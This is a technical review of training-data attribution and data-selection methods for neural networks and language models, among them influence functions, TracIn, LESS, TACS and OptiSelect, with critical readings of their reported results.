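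Bae and colleagues separated the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three arise because influence functions start from the existing model instead of a new one, use damping, and treat the model as if it had converged. The other two are the linear approximation and errors in solving for the inverse. The first three change what the formula estimates, and Bae and colleagues worked out what it estimates instead.

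Their answer is the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters that minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\hat\theta)\;-\;\frac1n\,\ell(z;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the existing model, and $D_i$ measures how far the output on sample $i$ has moved from its current value. For squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared change in the output. The first term penalizes changes to the model's current outputs, the second raises the loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\hat\theta$. Without the second term, $\hat\theta$ minimizes the objective, even if training stopped early.

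At $\hat\theta$, the curvature of the first term is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the first-order estimate of the parameter change is the damped influence function, $\frac1n(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$. Influence functions for networks thus estimate how the model would change if one sample were unlearned while the other outputs stayed nearly the same. This helps explain an existing model, but nothing in a fresh training run keeps those outputs close to their old values.

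### Covariances and exact derivatives

Bayesian influence functions replace the inverse Hessian with covariances of losses around the trained model, which still account for curvature. Kreer and colleagues report that this method achieves state-of-the-art results in predicting the effects of retraining.

In the example with curvatures 10 and 1, the variance of the parameters in the first direction would be one-tenth of that in the second. With variances of 0.1 and 1, the covariance of the two losses is $3\times0.1-1\times1=-0.7$, which equals the value of the influence function, while the dot product is +2.

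The method still depends on how tightly the sampling stays around the trained model. A quadratic penalty on distance acts like damping, so too strong a penalty would make the harmful sample look helpful again. Sampling too briefly could cause a similar error, because the parameters wouldn't have spread far enough in the flat direction.

MAGIC instead differentiates through the whole training run. It holds the starting parameters and data order fixed, so its target contains none of the seed noise that lowers ordinary LDS values. A high LDS for MAGIC therefore isn't directly comparable with one for TRAK, which must predict an average over seeds. MAGIC is better suited to predicting how one specific run would have ended with slightly different data.

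Exact derivatives also don't guarantee accurate predictions over long runs. In the arithmetic experiments by Lee and colleagues, the rankings differed so much between seeds that even perfect scores for one run could be of little use for predicting the next.

### Do near-copies make retraining the wrong test?

Garima and colleagues defend TracIn by arguing that deleting one of several near-copies of a training sample changes nothing. If they are right, disagreement between the scores and leave-one-out retraining could be a fault of the test.

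Suppose a model answers a question correctly if its training data contains at least one of $k$ copies of a text, and incorrectly otherwise. A random half of the data includes each copy with a probability of about 1/2. The table gives the change in the probability of a correct answer.

| Number of copies | Effect of one copy when all the others are present | Average effect of one copy in random halves | Effect of all the copies together |
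|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 1 |

Leave-one-out retraining gives no credit to any copy of a sample that appears two or more times. Retraining on random halves gives substantial credit to pairs and triples, because a random half often leaves out every copy. It gives almost no credit to large groups, since only about one random half in 1,000 leaves out all ten copies of a sample. A method that gave each copy equal credit would have a correlation of 0.82 with the outcomes for two copies, but only 0.10 for ten.

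Small groups of near-copies don't seem to be the main reason TracIn disagrees with leave-one-out retraining. If they were, TracIn should do well on LDS, but it scored only 0.056 on CIFAR-10. Large groups can't easily explain the low score either, because they would make the outcomes hard to predict for any method that adds up scores, and TRAK predicted the same outcomes much better.

Removing a group of high-scoring samples is a fairer test for data with many copies, because copies tend to get similar scores and so are removed together. Yeh and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier this way, and the last-layer scores did badly even though the test accounted for near-copies.

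Park and colleagues did a similar experiment on facts learned by a language model with 300 million parameters, using a benchmark that marks which training texts state each fact. TRAK was better than TracIn at finding the marked texts but worse than BM25, a standard search method based on matching words. But removing the texts TRAK ranked highest and retraining made the model lose more of the facts than removing the marked texts did. The model can therefore learn a fact from texts that don't state it, and a search for near-copies of the fact can miss those texts.

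## Using the scores to choose or remove training data

Scores can be less accurate for choosing training data than for predicting the results of retraining, because a ranking that puts mostly useful samples near the top can improve a model even if many individual scores are far off. Offline selection scores samples with a finished run or a short warm-up run, then trains a fresh copy of the model on the best ones. Online selection works within a single run, drawing more samples than needed at each step, scoring them with the current model and training only on the best.

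### LESS and its 5% subsets

LESS was an early large test of offline selection for fine-tuning language models. Xia and colleagues pooled about 270,000 samples from four public instruction collections (Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant 1). They scored each sample against a few examples from each of three benchmarks and trained on the top 5%. Each benchmark has subtasks, such as school subjects or languages, and a sample's final score was its highest score on any subtask.

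Llama-2-7B trained on the whole pool scored 51.6 on MMLU, 54.0 on TydiQA and 43.2 on BBH. Training on the 5% subsets described earlier gave a higher score only on TydiQA, a multilingual reading test. The table gives the results for two other models.

| Data used | Llama-2-13B, MMLU | TydiQA | BBH | Mistral-7B, MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 54.5 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |
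| Random 5% | 53.4 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| 5% chosen with the model's own gradients | 54.0 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| 5% chosen with Llama-2-7B's gradients | 54.6 | 57.5 | 49.9 | 60.6 | 61.7 | 56.0 |

The paper's text reports a gain over random selection of 2 to 5 points, but its results show a gain of 0.6 to 3.7 points across the three models. When each model's own scores were used to select its training data, training on the subset beat training on the whole pool in five of nine cases.

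Data selected using Llama-2-7B's gradients worked about as well for training the other two models as data selected using their own gradients. This is surprising because Lee and colleagues found almost no agreement between rankings from different runs of the same model. LESS probably relies on coarser features that many models share, such as the kind of task a sample contains. For a TydiQA example in Bengali, the word-matching method BM25 selected other Bengali texts, while LESS selected an English sample that also required finding an answer in a passage.

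### The checkpoints depend on the data that trained them

Offline selection has a circular step. Suppose a model trains on a subset $S$ by taking very small gradient steps, and let $\theta_t^S$ be its parameters at time $t$. The fall in validation loss is then exactly the average, over the samples in $S$, of

$$F_S(z)=\int_0^T \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t^S)^{\top}\nabla L_V(\theta_t^S)\,dt.$$

This is the TracIn sum in continuous time, and it gives every sample in $S$ a score. But those scores depend on the path $\theta_t^S$, which depends on $S$. Replacing one sample changes the path and therefore the scores of all the other samples. Under Adam, the scores also depend on the running averages, which come from the same unknown run.

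Xia and colleagues avoided the problem by using checkpoints from a warm-up on a random 5% of the pool. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how much the warm-up data matters by running LESS with six different warm-up sets while keeping the pool, validation examples and scoring rule the same. The top 500 samples overlapped by 42% for a typical pair of warm-ups and by 7% for the least similar pair.

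Models trained on the resulting selections scored between 57.35 and 62.57 on TydiQA. This spread is weaker evidence than the overlaps because variation between seeds could explain it. In the paper's main experiments, LESS's TydiQA results had a standard deviation of about two points or more between seeds in three of four pools, and six runs with a standard deviation of two points would typically span about five points.

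The proposed remedy is Target-Aligned Candidate Selection (TACS), which warms up the model on the validation examples instead of the pool. It saves one checkpoint after the first pass over these examples, $\theta_1$, and another at the end, $\theta_E$. A candidate's score is the relative fall in its loss between them:

$$s(z)=\frac{\ell(z;\theta_1)-\ell(z;\theta_E)}{\max\{\ell(z;\theta_1),\varepsilon\}},$$

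where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This needs only two loss evaluations per candidate and no candidate gradients.

The method works because a dot product is symmetric. To first order, a small gradient step on the validation examples lowers a candidate's loss by $\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}\nabla L_V$, and a step on the candidate with the same learning rate would lower the validation loss by the same amount. Dividing the drop by the candidate's starting loss changes the ranking. A candidate whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2 scores 0.5, higher than the 0.25 for one whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, even though the second drop is larger.

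The warm-up must be long enough for the model to learn the task, but not so long that it memorizes a handful of examples. Yang, He and colleagues therefore held out part of the validation data and used the rest for the warm-up. They chose the learning rate and number of passes that made the gradient on the warm-up data align well with the gradient on the held-out data, and less well with the gradient on general instructions.

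TACS makes the warm-up independent of the pool, but the circularity remains because the final model trains on the selected samples and so follows a different training path from the one used for scoring.

The researchers tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B on four instruction pools, one at a time. The table averages over the pools.

| | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 56.22 | 42.00 | 48.61 |
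| Random subset | 55.72 | 48.07 | 47.40 |
| LESS | 55.69 | 59.69 | 47.55 |
| TACS | 56.08 | 60.89 | 47.85 |
| Whole pool | 54.42 | 51.97 | 47.34 |

TACS did slightly better than LESS on all three benchmarks. But on MMLU and BBH, fine-tuning made the model worse on average, regardless of the data. Selection made a large difference on TydiQA. The base model scored 42.0, and fine-tuning it on data from the Open Assistant pool lowered the score to 32.8 with a random subset but raised it to 58.9 with the TACS subset.

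TACS used 58 GPU-hours to select data for three targets from four pools, compared with 187 for LESS. The saving shrinks as targets are added, because LESS can reuse its stored gradients for each new target. By the paper's formulas for compute, LESS needs less than TACS from seven targets onwards with one pool, and from ten with four pools.

### Gradients, embeddings and random choice

A selection method combines a way of representing samples with a rule for choosing among them, and most papers test only the combination. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues varied the two separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026). They compared LESS's gradient features with two representations that take less compute: RDS+, which averages the language model's internal activations over a text, and the output of an off-the-shelf sentence encoder. The main experiments trained Llama-2-7B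 on subsets of the Tulu V2 instruction collection and tested it on five tasks: BBH, TydiQA, MMLU-Pro, mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (Codex).

They sorted the pool by distance from the target examples, divided it into ten equal groups, and trained a separate model on 500 samples from each group. With gradient features, the loss on the target examples rose steadily with distance. The other representations showed little or no pattern, and in a few cases the most distant group gave the lowest loss.

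This is good evidence that gradient similarity measures something relevant to loss. The task scores were less clear, because the closest group by sentence embedding scored better than the closest group by gradient on four of the five tasks, even though its loss was much higher.

The researchers next selected between 500 and 10,000 samples with each representation. Gradient features gave the lowest loss on every task and the best task scores on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro. RDS+ was best on GSM8K, and random selection was competitive on Codex when more samples were selected. On another pool, Dolci Instruct, both of the representations that need less compute matched or beat gradient features on task scores, so an advantage on one pool may not carry over to another.

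The rule for choosing samples matters too. LESS scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any target example and selects the top scorers, which can leave some target examples with no matches. Suppose there are two target examples and room for three samples. The closest candidates to the first example have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the closest to the second have 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. LESS selects the three candidates closest to the first example. A round-robin rule selects the best remaining candidate for each target example in turn, so it picks those with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8.

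With gradient features held fixed, round-robin selection generally did best at small budgets, and LESS's rule did consistently worse than the others. At larger budgets, rules based on optimal transport did best. These rules select a set of examples whose distribution resembles that of the target examples. These patterns also disappeared with Dolci Instruct.

Random selection caught up as the budget grew, partly because every method must eventually take the whole pool. Nayak and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the advantage of selection shrinks as the budget increases, but the proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, so it is only a rough guide to language models. They also found settings in which even the strongest methods did no better than the model without fine-tuning, as happened with TACS on MMLU and BBH.

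Gradient features take the most computation, because every candidate needs a forward and a backward pass. Computing them with a smaller model can reduce this. In tests, models with as few as 135 million parameters selected useful samples for much larger ones.

### Choosing samples at each training step

Online selection avoids the mismatch between scoring and training because the same model scores the candidates and trains on them. GREATS (2024) scores each candidate by the dot product of its gradient with the current validation gradient, then picks samples one at a time to account for overlap between them. OPUS (2026) replaces the plain gradient with the step that AdamW or Muon would take. OptiSelect, by Fan and colleagues, extends this to other optimizers.

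First-order scores treat each candidate separately, so two copies of a good text both rank highly, although the second usually adds less. OPUS and OptiSelect use the redundancy penalty described earlier to lower the score of any candidate that resembles samples already picked.

Suppose the validation gradient is $(1,1)$, the learning rate is 0.5 and the program can pick two samples. Two identical candidates have gradient $(2,0)$ and a third has $(0,1.5)$. Their initial scores are 1, 1 and 0.75. After the program picks one of the copies, the penalty for the other is the squared learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, or $0.25\times4=1$. This reduces its score to zero, so the program picks the third candidate next.

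The penalty doesn't always prevent the program from picking duplicates. At a learning rate of 0.005, it would reduce the second copy's score by only 1%, and the program would pick both copies. Adam's rescaling can make the gradients much longer, which strengthens the penalty.

Fan and colleagues pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 4.2 billion tokens and models with 720 million parameters on 14 billion tokens. They computed the validation gradient on 4,096 sequences built from five benchmarks and refreshed it every 1,000 steps. The table gives the loss on held-out questions from the same five benchmarks.

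| Optimizer | 124M, standard | 124M, OptiSelect | 720M, standard | 720M, OptiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.361 | 3.241 | 2.995 | 2.891 |
| AdEMAMix | 3.410 | 3.274 | 3.004 | 2.908 |
| Sophia | 3.486 | 3.458 | 3.049 | 3.026 |
| Lion | 3.417 | 3.399 | 3.018 | 3.022 |
| D-Muon | 3.455 | 3.471 | 2.993 | 2.944 |

Selection lowered the loss by about 0.1 or more for AdamW and for AdEMAMix, a variant that adds a slower-moving average of past gradients. The loss changed by at most 0.03 for Sophia and Lion. Each result comes from one random seed, so changes that small may be noise.

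These comparisons give both models the same number of training steps on batches of the same size. But OptiSelect also computes gradients for the half of the candidates that it discards, so it processes twice as many tokens as standard training. When Fan and colleagues ran standard training on all the tokens that OptiSelect had processed, it had lower loss and higher accuracy than OptiSelect with all five optimizers.

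In their theory, drawing twice as many candidates as the batch can hold is best, because this gives the most *extra* progress per text read. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, keeping the best half raises the average score by $0.80\sigma$. This requires reading two texts for each one kept, so the gain is $0.40\sigma$ per text read. Keeping the best quarter raises the average by $1.27\sigma$ but requires reading four texts for each one kept, so the gain is only $0.32\sigma$ per text read.

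The calculation leaves out the progress that training on the rejected texts would have made. If the scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, standard training gains $\mu$ per text read, while training on only the higher-scoring half gains $(\mu+0.80\sigma)/2$. Selection is better only if $\sigma$ is more than 1.25 times $\mu$. Standard training did better in practice, so either the scores varied less than this or high-scoring texts lowered the loss less than predicted.

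Selecting data only during certain parts of training also reduces the extra computation. When Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on the Pile, they used gradient similarity to choose batches only in the early and late phases where they had found influence to be highest. These phases covered less than half of training, but the improvement was about as large as with selection throughout. Selecting only in the first phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half of the improvement.

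### Looking several steps ahead

GREATS and OptiSelect ask which samples would lower the validation loss most at the current step. Offline AdamW-influence asks which lowered it most by the end of training. Deng and colleagues treat these as opposite ends of one scale, where the horizon $K$ is the number of later steps that the score takes into account:

$$s_t^{(K)}(z)=\nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top}\,\delta\theta_{t+K+1}(z).$$

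Here $\delta\theta_{t+K+1}(z)$ is the estimated parameter gap that would remain $K$ steps after skipping $z$, computed with the AdamW recurrence described earlier. With $K=0$, the score covers only the immediate update.

A longer horizon shows whether later training will keep or undo a sample's effect, but the estimate accumulates more error. The researchers tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps for a small MNIST network.

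| Learning rate | Best horizon tried |
|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 5 steps |
| $10^{-3}$ | 10 steps |
| $10^{-4}$ | 25 steps |

The best horizon grew as the learning rate fell, as predicted from the way errors accumulate. At the lowest rate, the best horizon was the longest one tested, so an even longer one might have done better. The best horizon could also have grown because the model changes less over a given number of updates when the steps are smaller, so a longer horizon is needed to capture any fading of a sample's effect.

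They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of the Tulu 3 instruction data, with TydiQA as the target and a horizon of two steps for online AdamW-influence. The table gives perplexity on the test set. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Method | All parameters, half kept | All parameters, 80% kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
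| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Online AdamW-influence gave the lowest perplexity in every column. Matching the score to the optimizer helped in each online comparison, though the gain was small with LoRA and 80% of the data. With LoRA and half the data, online SGD-influence beat offline AdamW-influence, so selecting online mattered more there than matching the optimizer.

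The comparison includes neither random selection nor training on all the data, so it ranks the selection methods but doesn't show whether selecting data helped.

### Removing samples that score badly

The same scores can be used to clean a dataset. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues applied In-Run Data Shapley to GPT-2's training on the Pile, about 16% of the texts received negative scores, although the Pile's creators had already filtered it several times. Many of these texts were visibly noisy. After the researchers removed the negatively scored texts, training converged faster and the model performed better.

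The result supports using the scores for cleaning, but it doesn't mean that 16% of the Pile is harmful. Even if every text were equally helpful, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation equal to the average score would make 16% of the scores negative. A clean text can also score badly because it has little in common with the validation data. Removing such texts could speed up learning on that validation set but leave the model with less general knowledge.

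Ding and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify 5,000 film-review excerpts from SST-2 as positive or negative. They then removed either the samples with the lowest scores or the same number at random, and retrained the model. They ran this comparison with AdamW and Adam-aware scores, and again with SGD and SGD scores. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

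| Share removed | Adam, lowest scores | Adam, random | Margin | SGD, lowest scores | SGD, random | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.76 | 87.04 | 1.72 | 83.92 | 81.31 | 2.61 |
| 20% | 87.16 | 86.81 | 0.35 | 82.28 | 77.06 | 5.22 |
| 30% | 86.81 | 86.01 | 0.80 | 71.17 | 67.60 | 3.57 |

In every comparison, removing the lowest-scoring samples was better than removing samples at random. The table doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that SGD scores are a weaker guide for pruning data in Adam-based training. Accuracy was higher with Adam because AdamW trained the better classifier, even when samples were removed at random. The scores' contribution, measured by the margin over random removal, was larger with SGD at every level.

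The larger margins don't prove that SGD scores are better either. Randomly removing 30% of the samples cut SGD's accuracy to 67.6%, which suggests that those models had not finished learning. Removing samples also reduced the number of updates, so accuracy could fall further and a good selection could preserve more of it. A fair test would prune the same dataset with each set of scores and train with AdamW both times, which the experiment didn't do.

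The margins under Adam are also close in size to random variation. The test set has 872 examples, so 0.35 points is a difference of three examples. Accuracy was 86.12% after removing the *highest*-scoring 20%, compared with 85.55% after removing the highest-scoring 10%. Reliable scores should produce the opposite, and the result suggests that accuracy varies randomly by at least half a point.

### Small validation sets

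All these methods depend on a validation gradient, often computed from very few examples. LESS used 285 examples for MMLU, 69 for BBH and nine for TydiQA. It averaged gradients only within a subtask, so the validation gradient for each TydiQA language came from a single example.

A simple model shows how noisy such a gradient can be. Suppose each example's gradient is a shared vector, which represents the task, plus independent noise $r$ times as long. The average over $n$ examples then has a cosine with the shared vector of about

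$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2/n}}.$$

If $r=10$, the cosine is 0.10 for one example, 0.37 for 16 and 0.99 for 4,096. When the set is small, some training samples will score highly because they match accidental features of its examples instead of the task. LESS's gains on TydiQA show that even one example per language can be enough to find useful data, perhaps because much of what the model has to learn is the answer format.

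The Llama experiments by Deng and colleagues suggest that online selection can overfit a small validation set. Almost all of its apparent advantage over offline selection was specific to the 16 TydiQA validation examples used to guide the selection. With full-parameter training on 80% of the data, online AdamW-influence gave a perplexity 0.098 lower than the offline version on those examples, but only 0.006 lower on the full test set. With LoRA, the differences were 0.113 and 0.013.

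### Lower loss and better answers

The scores estimate changes in loss, but people usually want better answers. Suppose a model chooses between two options and gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. Raising this to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.41 without changing the answer. Raising the probability on another question from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the loss by only 0.20 but corrects a wrong answer. A selection method that minimizes average loss will rank the first change higher.

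Validation loss is an even weaker guide to accuracy when answers are longer. The loss measures how well the model predicts each token of a reference answer, given the correct text so far. When the model writes its own answer, an early mistake can make the rest wrong, and a correct answer may be worded quite differently from the reference. Xia and colleagues found that lower validation loss did not always mean higher accuracy in their experiments.

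The choice of optimizer can matter more than the data selection. Of the five 720-million-parameter models trained with OptiSelect, the AdamW model had the lowest loss on the target benchmarks, at 2.891. The D-Muon model had a higher loss, 2.944, but the highest average accuracy.
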